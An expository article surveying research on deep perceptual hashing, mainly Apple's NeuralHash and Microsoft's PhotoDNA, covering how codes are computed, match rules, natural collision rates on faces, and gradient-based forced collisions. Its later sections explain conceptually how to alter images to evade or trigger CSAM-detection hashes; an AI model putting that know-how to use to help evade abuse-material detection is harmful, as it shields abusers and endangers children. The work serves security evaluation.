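# Adversarial robustness of deep perceptual hashing after NeuralHash

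## How NeuralHash turns an image into 96 bits

A perceptual hash gives similar-looking images equal or close codes. Online services use these codes to find copies of known images, such as copyrighted pictures, terrorist propaganda and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The service computes a short code for each upload and compares it with a list of known images' codes, so it doesn't need to store the images. In older designs, engineers chose which image features the code should reflect, while a deep perceptual hash takes its features from a trained neural network.

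The codes have to survive compression, resizing and cropping, because people do these things to pictures all the time. Whether they also survive deliberate attacks is a harder question, which a series of studies examined from 2021 on. An attacker may want to get a listed image past the check or make a harmless image trigger it. Researchers had already studied such attacks on older hashes. In August 2021, Apple announced NeuralHash, a deep perceptual hash that would run on its customers' own devices, where anyone with the skill could reverse-engineer it.

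Apple planned to check photos on the device before they went to iCloud Photos, an approach known as client-side scanning. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), the device would compare them against hashes of known CSAM from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and other child-safety organisations. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued against client-side scanning in general, and credited Apple with delaying its launch after outsiders published attacks on the hash. Apple later withdrew the proposal, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* that the hash function remains on all Apple devices for an undisclosed purpose, and that a new version seems to have reached macOS in early 2024.

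### Why a perceptual hash is not a cryptographic one

In computer security, "hash" usually means a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if a single pixel of a photo changes. This makes it well suited to detecting any change to a file, but it can't be used to find a recompressed copy. A perceptual hash has to stay the same, or nearly the same, after small changes like these and still differ between different photos.

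Perceptual and cryptographic hashes both have collisions, meaning different inputs with the same output. NeuralHash takes in 360 × 360 pixels with three colour values each, or 388,800 numbers. At 256 levels per number, that makes 2 to the power of 3,110,400 possible inputs for only 2 to the power of 96 codes, so there must be an enormous number of collisions. Nobody can find collisions in a cryptographic hash in practice, because an attacker can't tell from the output whether an attempt was close. A perceptual hash gives similar images similar codes, so an attacker who changes an image a little can see whether its code has moved towards the target.

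The usual security definitions therefore need rewording. For a cryptographic hash, it should be infeasible, given one input, to find any second input with the same hash (a "second preimage"). For a perceptual hash, finding one is easy by design, since a resized copy will often do. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel instead require that it be infeasible to find a *perceptually different* image with the same hash, which makes the definition depend on human judgement. They list changes that leave a picture the same (minor changes in colour, small distortions, lower resolution, added logos, noise), but no formula settles every case.

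### From pixels to bits

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Risks of Client-Side Scanning for the Use Case NeuralHash*, describe the pipeline using a copy they extracted from a Mac. NeuralHash first resizes the image to 360 × 360 pixels in colour. It then passes the image through a modified MobileNetV3, a compact image-recognition network designed for phones, with about 1.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The network outputs 128 real numbers, called the feature vector, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin in a space of 128 dimensions. Copies of one photo should give arrows that point in almost the same direction.

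The remaining step turns the arrow into bits by locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods that tend to give nearby points the same code. NeuralHash uses 96 hyperplanes through the origin. A hyperplane is the higher-dimensional version of a line that cuts a sheet of paper in two, and each one contributes a bit according to which side of it the arrow falls on. In symbols, the device multiplies the feature vector *z* by a fixed matrix *B* of 96 rows and 128 columns:

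*y* = *Bz*, and bit *i* of the hash is 1 if *y*ᵢ ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The result is 96 bits, usually written as 24 hexadecimal digits. The sign test discards the magnitude of each *y*ᵢ, so 0.01 and 20 both become 1.

A toy version with two features, (*u*, *v*), and three lines illustrates the consequences. Lines A, B and C test the signs of *u*, *u* − 2*v* and *v* − *u*.

| Feature vector | A: *u* | B: *u* − 2*v* | C: *v* − *u* | Code |
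|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (3.0, 1.4) | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 110 |
| Shifted right, (3.2, 1.4) | 3.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 110 |
| Shifted up, (3.0, 1.6) | 3.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 100 |

Both shifts have length 0.2, but the shift to the right moves the point away from line B and leaves the code unchanged, while the upward shift crosses line B and flips the middle bit. Whether a change alters the code depends on its direction and the point's distance to the nearest line, as well as on its size. The middle bit is the easiest to flip here because the original point lies about 0.09 from line B and more than 1 from each of the other lines.

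With 96 hyperplanes there are many more chances to lie near one. Suppose the hyperplanes are drawn at random. The chance that a given hyperplane separates two feature vectors is then the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, because the hyperplane has to pass through the gap. The chance that all 96 bits agree is

(1 − angle/180)⁹⁶.

Two vectors 1.8 degrees apart have a 38% chance of getting the same 96-bit code. At 10 degrees the chance is about 0.4%. Two vectors at right angles differ in 48 bits on average. For a copy to get the same code more often than not, its feature vector has to be within about 1.3 degrees of the original's. These figures are averages over possible matrices, and NeuralHash has one fixed matrix, so they are no substitute for measurements.

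Training has to supply that closeness. Apple trained the network contrastively, that is, on comparisons between images and without labels for what the images show. An original goes in together with an edited copy and with some unrelated picture, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the copy's feature vector moves towards the original's while the unrelated one moves away. One common way to write the penalty is

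max(0, *d*(original, copy) − *d*(original, unrelated) + *m*),

where *d* is a distance between feature vectors and *m* is a margin. The penalty falls to zero once the unrelated picture is farther away than the copy by at least *m*. Repeated over a great many images, this gives a network whose output barely moves under the edits in the training set.

NeuralHash is meant to identify copies of the same image after transcoding, resizing or cropping, so two different photographs of the same dog should get different codes. Apple (2021), in a review of the system's threat model, stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier and was not trained on CSAM. Contrastive training of this kind rewards stability under edits that engineers thought to generate, but these do not normally include changes computed from the network itself to alter its output.

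### What counted as a match

The Hamming distance compares two codes by counting the positions where they differ. It is given either as a number of bits or as a share of the total. In the toy example, 110 and 100 are at distance 1, or one third. In NeuralHash, a single bit is about 1% of the code.

A system also needs a match rule to decide whether two hashes count as the same image. The rule can require exact equality or allow the hashes to differ by up to a set number of bits. Later papers disagree about which rule Apple had proposed. The difference matters because exact equality makes it easier to hide a listed image but harder to make a harmless one match. To hide a listed image under exact equality, an attacker has to flip only one of the 96 bits. If the rule tolerated ten differing bits, the attacker would have to flip eleven. Making a harmless image match requires all 96 bits to be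 right under exact equality, whereas a threshold allows a few to be wrong.

Apple's own texts suggest that NeuralHash matches images by exact equality of their hashes. In its August 2021 technology summary, Apple says the hash is meant to ensure that "identical and visually similar images result in the same hash", and shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same code. Forsyth (2021), in *Apple’s CSAM detection technology*, a review written for Apple, says that resizing, cropping or compressing a picture "will not change its fingerprint". Forsyth still expects a "moderate" rate of missed copies, and relies on the tendency of people who keep CSAM to keep many images.

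These phrases could be loose, but the cryptography is stronger evidence that two hashes had to be identical to match. Apple compared hashes by private set intersection, a technique for finding the items two parties have in common without revealing the rest. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) defines the problem as set membership. The server holds a set of listed hashes and the device holds the hash of a photo. If the photo's hash is in the set, the server can eventually learn the data attached to it; if not, the server must learn nothing about the hash or that data. A hash one bit away from a listed one is not in the set. Before the comparison, the protocol also uses a cryptographic function to map each hash to a point on an elliptic curve. Similar hashes map to unrelated points, so the comparison can't detect how close two NeuralHash codes were.

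The word "fuzzy" in the protocol's full name refers to the synthetic matches that the device adds, though some readers may have taken it to mean approximate matching. Synthetic matches are dummy records that look like real ones, so the server cannot tell exactly how many true matches an account has while the number is low.

Abelson and colleagues also note that NeuralHash requires numerically equal codes, as did Eric Rescorla in 2021 on his blog Educated Guesswork. Rescorla added that rounding errors build up through the network's more than 200 layers, so different devices could compute slightly different codes for the same photo. Apple would have to make the results consistent or put every likely variant on the list. Listing several codes for one image could give a system some tolerance without a distance threshold.

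Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel disagree, writing that Apple's published documents also count near-collisions, pairs of codes that almost agree, as matches. That is hard to reconcile with the protocol, which has no step that could use the distance between codes, and their own NeuralHash experiments count only exact collisions. The better reading is that Apple's match rule required identical codes and that all the tolerance for changes to an image came from the network. On that reading, flipping one bit was enough to evade the system Apple proposed, as long as the altered code was not also on the list. A study that requires a larger distance is testing a stricter standard of evasion than Apple's design imposed.

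### PhotoDNA and PDQ

PhotoDNA, which companies were already using before NeuralHash, relies on conventional image processing and has no neural network. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed it in 2009, and it is the main function NCMEC uses to detect CSAM. It describes a picture by 144 numbers from 0 to 255, each of which takes eight bits, for a total of 1,152 bits. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, so outside researchers work from leaked code that returns a hash for any image without revealing the mathematics.

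PhotoDNA needs a threshold because its code is so long that exact matching would catch little beyond identical files. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold or the distance measure. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel follow earlier researchers in using the straight-line distance between the two lists of 144 numbers, with cut-offs of 150 and 175. At a distance of 150, corresponding numbers typically differ by 12.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

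PDQ, which Facebook released as open source in 2019, is based on pHash, an older public design. It separates a small greyscale copy of the image into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, keeps a 16 × 16 block of the coarse ones, and gives each a 1 if its strength is above the median or a 0 if it is below. Users compare the resulting 256-bit hashes by checking the Hamming distance between them against a threshold.

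Longer hashes pose a greater privacy risk because they can hold more information about the image. Abelson and colleagues cite work by Neal Krawetz that reconstructed 26 × 26 grey thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes, sometimes clearly enough to identify a face. They judged NeuralHash much less vulnerable to such reconstruction because its hashes are shorter.

### Getting hold of the function

Scanning systems had traditionally relied on secrecy. Dropbox, for example, declines to say anything meaningful about how it scans its customers' files (Caudill, 2021). A company can keep a function secret as long as it runs only on the company's servers, but Apple's design put the function on the device. Schneier (2021) reported in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* that an early version had shipped in iOS 14.3, months before Apple announced its plan. On 18 August 2021, about two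 weeks after the announcement, a GitHub user called Asuhariet Ygvar published details of the extracted model, and the first deliberate collision followed within hours. Apple replied that the extracted model was not the final version.

Academic groups then extracted NeuralHash themselves. Hintersdorf and colleagues took the network's parameters and the hashing matrix from macOS 11.6 and rebuilt the model in a standard research framework. They checked the copy by hashing 100,000 images with it and with a separately extracted version, and the outputs differed in one bit out of 9.6 million. Their results therefore describe the function on that Mac almost exactly, but not necessarily the version Apple would have launched. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted the model from an iPhone running iOS 16.2, and later found very similar rates of false matches in the newer macOS version.

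Extraction changed what an attacker could be assumed to know. A white-box attacker knows the function's internals and, for a neural network, can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each of the 388,800 colour values. A black-box attacker can only feed in images and observe the outputs, or attack a substitute function in the hope that the same altered image also works on the real one.

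Apple's protocol would have given the user even less than ordinary black-box access, because the device never learned whether a photo had matched. Forsyth found this reassuring because, without feedback, people with illegal images could not find out which ones were safe to upload. But this argument holds only if users cannot run the hash function themselves. Anyone with the extracted model can hash an image before and after altering it and see whether the code has changed, without an answer from Apple's server. The list of hashes did stay hidden, which is a real obstacle for someone trying to match an entry on it, but much less of one for someone who already has a listed image and wants to change its code.

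### Measuring how much an image changed

An attack is of little use if it ruins the image, so studies report how much the altered image differs from the original. Two common measures use the differences between corresponding colour values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute difference. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the ordinary straight-line distance. A perturbation budget is the maximum change an attacker is allowed to make, as measured by one of these norms.

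The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two alterations in opposite order. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, brightening every value of a 360 × 360 image by 1/255, which no one would notice, gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 2.4. Changing a single pixel from black to white instead gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible, but an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7. All four figures double on a scale from −1 to 1. Perturbation budgets from different papers are therefore comparable only when they use the same norm, pixel scale and, for ℓ2, image size.

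Neither norm takes any account of where in the picture the changes fall. The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to come closer to what people see. It compares two images in small windows, by average brightness (*μ*), contrast (the variance *σ*²) and the degree to which light and dark vary together (the covariance *σ*ₓᵧ):

SSIM = (2*μ*ₓ*μ*ᵧ + *c*₁)(2*σ*ₓᵧ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*ₓ² + *μ*ᵧ² + *c*₁)(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ² + *c*₂)),

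where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over the windows, and 1 means identical. A high average can still hide a conspicuous patch in one corner. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel thought that no such metric covered everything they meant by similarity, and judged their image pairs against written criteria instead.

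## Collisions between unmodified images

A natural collision occurs when two different-looking images have matching perceptual hashes although nobody altered either image. In a forced collision, someone changes an image until its hash matches that of a chosen, different-looking one. Natural collisions determine how many false alarms a service raises when nobody is attacking it. Anyone who can run the hash can also look for natural collisions by hashing a large collection of pictures.

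Near-collisions between different-looking images count as false matches only if the system matches hashes within a distance threshold, as PhotoDNA does. Apple's system probably required identical hashes, so near-collisions would not have counted as matches.

### How soon a collision should appear

Collisions turn up much sooner than the number of possible codes suggests, because each new image can collide with every earlier one. The same effect makes a shared birthday more likely than not in a room of only 23 people, who form 253 pairs. If any one pair of images matches with probability *p*, the expected number of matching pairs among *N* images is

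*p* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2,

which reaches 1 when *N* is about √(2/*p*). An ideal 96-bit hash would spread unrelated images evenly over all its codes, so *p* would be 1/2⁹⁶. The first collision should then come after roughly 2⁴⁸ images, or about 280 trillion (this "birthday bound" ignores a constant factor close to 1).

The number of images expected before the first false match falls quickly as the match rule tolerates more differing bits. If codes up to ten bits apart counted as matches in an ideal 96-bit hash, each code would match about 13 trillion others, and the first false match should come after about 110 million images.

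### Early counts on general photographs

Apple published the first figures on false matches in August 2021. It compared 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with the hash list made from NCMEC's collection, and human inspection confirmed three false matches, or one per 33 million photographs. A separate run with about 500,000 adult pornographic images produced none. Adult pornography presumably looks more like the listed material than ordinary photos do, so this result is relevant, but the sample was small. Even if the true rate were one in a million, a run of that size would produce no false matches about 60% of the time.

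Apple planned for that higher rate of one in a million. It proposed to ignore an account until 30 of its photos had matched, which was meant to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. On Educated Guesswork, Rescorla found the procedure fairly reasonable as long as nobody was attacking the system. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to nearly six million photos. But errors within one library may not be independent. A parent may keep hundreds of similar pictures of the same child, and if one happens to match a listed image, the others are more likely to match as well.

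The first outside count of NeuralHash collisions came two weeks after Apple's announcement, in Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021). Brad Dwyer, a co-founder of the computer-vision company, hashed the 1,431,168 pictures in ImageNet, a public research collection. Sorting the hashes put equal ones next to each other, so the search took only a few hours. Excluding 8,272 exact duplicate files, Dwyer found 595 collisions. Nearly all were between resized, cropped or watermarked copies of the same picture, which the hash is designed to match. Two were natural collisions between different pictures, one pairing a nail with a ski and the other a hatchet with a nematode worm.

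The two collisions occurred among about 1.02 trillion distinct pairs, a rate of one in 512 billion. Dwyer gave the rate as two in 2 trillion, which counts every pair twice. The rate is very low, but an ideal 96-bit hash would have had practically no chance of producing even one collision in a collection of this size.

Comparing this with Apple's result requires the length of the list, which Apple did not give. The two rates per pair would match if the list had about 15,000 entries. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, mentions a figure of 300,000 images for the UK's Internet Watch Foundation, which also keeps such a list. If the list were that long, Apple's rate would be one in 10 trillion pairs, about 20 times lower than Dwyer's. Dwyer thought the two results were plausibly similar, and that NeuralHash performed better than expected. Dwyer also suspected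 that the rate might be lower still on material like that on the list, because both ImageNet collisions involved objects on plain backgrounds.

*Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared each of a million Flickr photos with 50 others chosen at random. On average, NeuralHash codes differed in 49.7% of their bits, very close to the ideal of 50%. The distances had a standard deviation of 6.0 percentage points, while an ideal 96-bit hash would have 5.1. That spread matches an ideal hash of about 69 bits. The closest pair differed in five bits, but the study had removed only exact duplicate files, so the pair may have been two versions of one photo. The 50 million comparisons covered just 0.01% of the possible pairs, and at the ImageNet rate they had almost no chance of including a natural collision.

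### Celebrity faces

In work published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium studied collisions between pictures that resemble each other. They hashed 202,599 celebrity portraits from CelebA, a public research dataset, and an equal number of pictures without people from another dataset, PASS. They also made four blurred versions of the portraits, because people who share CSAM may blur faces to hide an abuser's identity. Within each version, they blurred every image the same way, without trying to produce any particular hash. When the researchers could not tell whether two colliding images looked alike, they counted the pair as a legitimate match.

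The pictures without people produced no natural collisions. The unblurred portraits produced 12, each between two images, and the first appeared after about 70,000 images (roughly 2¹⁶). Dwyer had found a natural collision between images of a nail and a ski almost five years earlier, although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call theirs the first exact natural collisions found in NeuralHash. Their new finding is that pairs of face images collide about 300 times as often as pairs of ImageNet images.

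They traced the difference to biased bits. For 30,000 random images from each set, they counted how often each of the 96 bits was 1, which should be half the time. In the pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. In the portraits, 30 bits fell outside that range, and two of them had the same value in more than 80% of the images. These counts understate how many bits are biased, because the range reflects the variation expected within a single 96-bit code. Over 30,000 images, an unbiased bit should be 1 within about one percentage point of half the time.

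Biased bits make collisions more likely. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *p*ᵢ, two images agree on it with probability *p*ᵢ² + (1 − *p*ᵢ)². This is 0.5 for a fair bit and 0.68 for a bit that equals 1 in 80% of images. If the bits are independent, multiplying these probabilities for all 96 bits gives the chance that two codes are equal. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used this to predict when the first collision should appear in each set. The table gives their predictions, converted from powers of two, next to what they found.

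| Images | Bits outside 35–65% | First collision predicted, if bits are independent | First collision found | Images in natural collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 250 trillion | none | 0 |
| Faces, unblurred | 30 | 12 trillion | 70,000 | 24 |
| Faces, light blur | 39 | 2.4 trillion | 38,000 | 25 |
| Blur on the face only | 49 | 510 billion | 70,000 | 12 |
| Faces, medium blur | 51 | 190 billion | 6,200 | 260 |
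| Faces, heavy blur | 61 | 18 billion | 3,100 | 588 |

The predictions are far too high for every set of faces, so the bits cannot be independent. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested this directly by measuring how often two positions in the code have the same value. Fair, independent bits would agree half the time. On the pictures without people, only 0.22% of the pairs of positions agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 14% on unblurred portraits and 48% on heavily blurred ones. Bias accounts for some of this, because two independent bits that are each 1 in 80% of images will agree 68% of the time. The gap between 12 trillion and 70,000 is much harder to attribute to bias.

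Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking into solutions. The counts are therefore reliable, whatever they imply for a real scanning system. The newer macOS version of NeuralHash produced 12 collisions on the unblurred portraits, the same number as the earlier version, but more on the blurred ones: 50 instead of 12 with light blur, 90 instead of 6 when only the face was blurred, and more than 1,000 instead of 270 with heavy blur.

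PhotoDNA's matching threshold offsets much of the advantage of its longer code. At a threshold of 150, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one pair of different-looking portraits that matched, with a distance of 144. At 175 they found 32 such pairs, the first after about 25,000 images, though the looser threshold also missed fewer true copies. They say these results hold for the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

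Steinebach had earlier found no false matches at distances up to 200 and suggested a threshold between 150 and 175. That test compared 2,000 photos of cheerleaders with each other and 600 varied photos with a collection of 160,000, about 98 million pairs in all. The portraits form 20.5 billion pairs. Even at the false-match rate the KU Leuven researchers measured for a threshold of 175, Steinebach's test would probably have found none. Steinebach called the experiments minimal compared with practical use and warned that services might need a lower threshold.

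### The effective length of a hash

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel summarise their counts by asking how long an ideal hash would have to be to collide equally often. With *n*′ independent, fair bits, a pair matches with probability 1/2 to the power of *n*′. Each of *N* images has *N* − 1 possible partners, so the number of images involved in collisions, *q*, is about *N*² divided by 2 to the power of *n*′, as long as collisions are rare. Solving for the length gives

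*n*′ ≈ log₂(*N*²/*q*).

On the unblurred portraits, the 96-bit NeuralHash collides as often as an ideal hash of about 31 bits. Here *N* is 202,599 and *q* is 24, so *N*²/*q* is 1.71 billion, or 2^30.7. Excluding the 4,629 portraits that duplicate or closely resemble others lowers the exponent to 30.6. The first version of the work, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2024), put the effective length at 32 bits. With heavy blur, the effective length falls to 26 bits.

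The same calculation works for the other counts. The table's last column shows the chance that one uploaded image matches something on a list of 300,000 entries, calculated by multiplying the rate per pair by 300,000.

| Hash and images | Natural collisions (pairs) | Pairs compared | Rate per pair | Effective bits | Rate per upload, 300,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 2 | 1.02 trillion | 1 in 512 billion | 38.9 | 1 in 1.7 million |
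| NeuralHash, unblurred faces | 12 | 20.5 billion | 1 in 1.7 billion | 30.7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| PhotoDNA at 150, unblurred faces | 1 | 20.5 billion | 1 in 20.5 billion | 34.3 | 1 in 68,000 |
| PhotoDNA at 175, unblurred faces | 32 | 20.5 billion | 1 in 640 million | 29.3 | 1 in 2,100 |

The set without people is left out because it had no collisions in 20.5 billion pairs, which only indicates that its collision rate is probably below one in 7 billion. At the ImageNet rate, a set of that size would most likely contain no collisions.

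A hash's effective length depends on the kind of image as well as the hash itself. For NeuralHash, it is about 69 bits when estimated from the spread of distances on Flickr, 39 from collisions on ImageNet and 31 from collisions on faces. The spread depends mostly on typical pairs, while collisions come from the few pairs that are unusually close.

The geometry of the hash suggests why faces do so badly. With random hyperplanes, two feature vectors at right angles have a 1 in 2⁹⁶ chance of getting equal codes. At 36 degrees the chance is about one in 2 billion, close to the measured rate for faces. A minority of much closer pairs would produce the same average, so the portraits need not all be that close together. In either case, a network that places portraits near one another leaves far fewer than 96 effective bits to tell them apart, even if the hyperplanes are random.

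### The claim of one in 50 billion

The best-known figure for PhotoDNA's accuracy is one error in 50 billion. Farid (2019) gave it to a US House committee as an "expected error rate" in *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*. He did not explain in the testimony where the number came from, or whether it applied to a pair of images or to an upload checked against a whole list. By 2023 the European Commission was describing it as an estimate "based on testing".

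The number may have started as a target. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, it was one of the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for any technology of this kind. An interviewer read out those requirements to Farid on the SafeToNet Foundation's podcast *Digital Crime Scenes* (2021). Farid agreed that they "were set up to fail" and said that any one of them would have been impossible at the time, "and even today".

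Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that NeuralHash and PhotoDNA both miss the target of one error in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. But they compare this per-pair target with the share of images in a set that collide with at least one other image in that set. For NeuralHash on the unblurred portraits, this share is 24 out of 202,599, or about 0.01%. It grows with the set, because each image has more possible partners. For the same hash, they project 0.06% for a million images, 0.55% for 10 million and 5.5% for 100 million. Even if a hash had an error rate of exactly one in 50 billion per pair, 0.2% of the images in a set of 100 million would collide, and the hash would seem to miss the target.

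If the claimed rate of one false match in 50 billion refers to pairs of images, the PhotoDNA result at a threshold of 150 does not refute it. At that rate, the 20.5 billion pairs of portraits should contain 0.4 false matches on average, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one, and the researchers found one. At a threshold of 175 they found 32, which rules out the claimed rate for these portraits, but Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses.

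If the claimed error rate of one in 50 billion is per upload, it is far too low for faces. With 300,000 listed portraits, even the stricter threshold would give one false match in roughly 68,000 uploaded portraits. This estimate rests on a single near-collision and could easily be off by a factor of ten or more, but the claimed rate differs from it by far more than that. Farid testified that Facebook had about a billion uploads a day. At that volume, one error in 50 billion uploads would mean one false match every 50 days, while one in 50 billion pairs, with 300,000 entries, would mean 6,000 a day.

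For a deployed system, the false-match rate per upload is the more useful measure, because a scanning service compares uploads with a list and has no reason to compare them with each other. The chance that a given photo triggers a false match depends on the length of the list and on how similar the photo is to the entries. This chance does not rise as more customers join, although the total number of false matches rises. The projection that 5.5% of 100 million portraits would collide therefore does not mean that a service with 100 million photos would flag 5.5% of them.

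Apple planned to flag an account only after 30 matches. Even if NeuralHash produced one false match in 5,700 photos, about 175 times worse than Apple's cautious assumption, an account with fewer than about 33,000 such photos would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches, provided errors were independent. The face result therefore does not by itself overturn Apple's estimate for most accounts. It does make the estimate depend more heavily on independence, which is most doubtful for people with many similar pictures of the same faces. Services that act on a single match lack the protection of a threshold and depend on human review to catch errors.

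Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12% after appeals in 2024, which they consider consistent with their own estimates. The agreement is probably a coincidence. Users can appeal only after a service has acted on their content, so Meta's figure most likely describes flagged items, while the paper's estimates describe all images in a set.

### From celebrity portraits to the material on the list

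Faces are a useful test for a hash because they appear often in both CSAM and the photos on people's phones. Researchers can't lawfully collect CSAM. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel approached organisations that have access to it, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted their work. The face dataset CelebA at least allowed them to check every collision by eye.

The dataset is still narrow, since most of the pictures are frontal portraits with little background and more than 70% show white people. When a face fills the frame, it largely determines the hash, whereas in most photos the room, the posture and other people also affect it. A false match in a real system also requires an image in a customer's library to resemble one on the list. If the list contained few portraits, a portrait's resemblance to other portraits would add little to its chance of matching. Leblanc-Albarel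 and Preneel acknowledge that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower.

Apple's test suggests that the difference could be large. If adult images collided with listed ones as often as celebrity portraits collide with each other, checking 500,000 of them against 300,000 entries should have produced nearly 90 false matches. Apple found none. At that rate, finding none would be likely only if the list had at most a few thousand entries. But Apple ran the test itself, did not describe the images, and may have used a different version of the hash than researchers later extracted. No outside group has repeated the test with the real list.

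## Collisions made on purpose

An attacker can alter a harmless picture so that its hash matches that of a listed image. In cryptographic terms, the altered picture is a second preimage. Finding one is harder than finding any two images that collide, because the attacker can't choose the hash. But the attacker needs only the listed image's hash, not the image itself.

No attack on an ideal 96-bit hash works better than trial and error. Each altered picture has one chance in 2⁹⁶ of matching a given code, so a machine that tested a billion pictures a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to find a match. Matching any one of 300,000 listed codes would still take about eight million years.

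NeuralHash is far easier to attack because it is differentiable up to its last step, so anyone with the model can compute gradients. The last step keeps only the sign of each of 96 values, which hides small changes, but anyone with the model can read the full values before that step.

In the three-line toy example, the original point had the code 110. Suppose the listed code is 100. Lines A and C already give the right bits, but line B gives 0.2 where the target needs a negative number. The attacker can treat that 0.2 as a penalty and look for changes to the picture that reduce it. The upward shift in the example brings line B to −0.2, so the penalty is zero and the codes match. With NeuralHash, the penalty is a sum over up to 96 bits, and the gradient shows how each colour value in the picture affects it.

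The target code imposes 96 conditions, while the attacker can adjust 388,800 colour values in the picture. A very large number of altered pictures would therefore satisfy all 96 conditions, and the attacker can look for one whose changes are hard to see. A cryptographic hash also has far more inputs than outputs, but it has no intermediate values that move gradually towards the target.

### Exact collisions before NeuralHash

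Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer of Facebook AI demonstrated forced collisions in November 2020, nine months before Apple announced its system. Their paper, *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, describes attacks on nine 256-bit hashes. Six of the hashes took their features from neural networks trained to recognise images. The other three, aHash, dHash and pHash, were hand-designed. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew the whole function, including the step that shrinks the image, and an attack succeeded only if all 256 bits matched.

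The experiment used 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures and another 1,000 pairs chosen by category. The attack produced exact collisions for 97% to 100% of pairs on the hand-designed hashes and 94% to 100% on the neural ones. Unaltered pictures collided 0.2% of the time on aHash and practically never on the others, so chance can't explain these rates. The attack had to change the pictures more for the hand-designed hashes, with an average distortion of 0.022 to 0.032 by the paper's ℓ2 measure, compared with 0.001 to 0.004 for the neural ones.

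Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also tested attackers who knew only part of the hash function. A hash is computed in steps, and if two images produce the same result at one step, they match at every later step. An attacker who can force an early match therefore doesn't need to know the later steps. Collisions carried over well between hashes built on the same network, even when the final conversion to bits differed, and between hand-designed hashes that shrank images in similar ways. Collisions made for a neural hash rarely worked on a hand-designed one, or the reverse.

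The two researchers concluded that a service has to keep its hashing algorithm secret, including general details such as which network it uses. Apple could not do this because its design ran the algorithm on users' devices.

### The first forced collisions in NeuralHash

Cory Cornelius produced a collision within hours of Ygvar publishing the extracted model. One image was a photograph of a dog, and the other was obviously artificial. Roboflow ran both through CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to words, which associated the first with dogs and the second with words such as "generated".

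This first example therefore showed that someone could make an image with a chosen code, but not that the image could look like an ordinary photograph. An attacker who wants a victim to keep a picture needs one that looks innocent. Later attacks started from real photographs.

The collisions did not surprise specialists. In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* on Educated Guesswork, Rescorla answered "Not much", because everyone analysing the system had already assumed such collisions were possible. Motherboard's *Apple defends its anti child abuse imagery tech after claims of hash collisions* quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who expected any collisions in the extracted model to exist in Apple's final version as well. The security researcher Ryan Duff told Motherboard that a customer's own photos had practically no chance of matching the list, but that someone else might be able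 to send the customer a picture that did. A low rate of natural collisions does not protect against pictures made to match.

Rescorla wondered whether every perceptual hash must allow different-looking images to share a code, and suggested a possible exception. If the hash were an 8 × 8 thumbnail, two images with the same hash would at least have to look alike when shrunk. The earlier results for aHash are discouraging, because the Facebook researchers forced a collision for every pair they tried. aHash also reduces a picture to a small grey grid, but it records only which cells are brighter than average. A hash that kept the full brightness of each cell would be stricter, but it would also reveal more of the picture.

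### Matching photographs to a stand-in list

Lukas Struppek and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran the largest published test of forced collisions in NeuralHash, which they presented at the FAccT conference in 2022. They couldn't use the real hash list, so they made a substitute by hashing 20,580 photographs of dogs. They then tried to alter each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures so that its hash matched one on the substitute list. The attacker in this test had the full model and knew every listed hash.

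Their attack penalised each bit that lay on the wrong side of its hyperplane, as in the toy example, and rewarded similarity to the original picture, measured by SSIM. It succeeded for 90.81% of the pictures. The mean SSIM was 0.965, so the typical altered picture kept nearly all of its original structure, although some may still have had visible flaws.

For each picture, the researchers aimed at the nearest code on the list. With an ideal 96-bit hash, a picture's code would differ from a random entry in 48 bits on average, but from the nearest of 20,580 entries in only about 28. Real NeuralHash codes are spread more widely, and with the spread that McKeown and Buchanan measured on Flickr photos, the nearest entry would be about 25 bits away. The attack therefore had to flip roughly half as many bits as it would for a random target.

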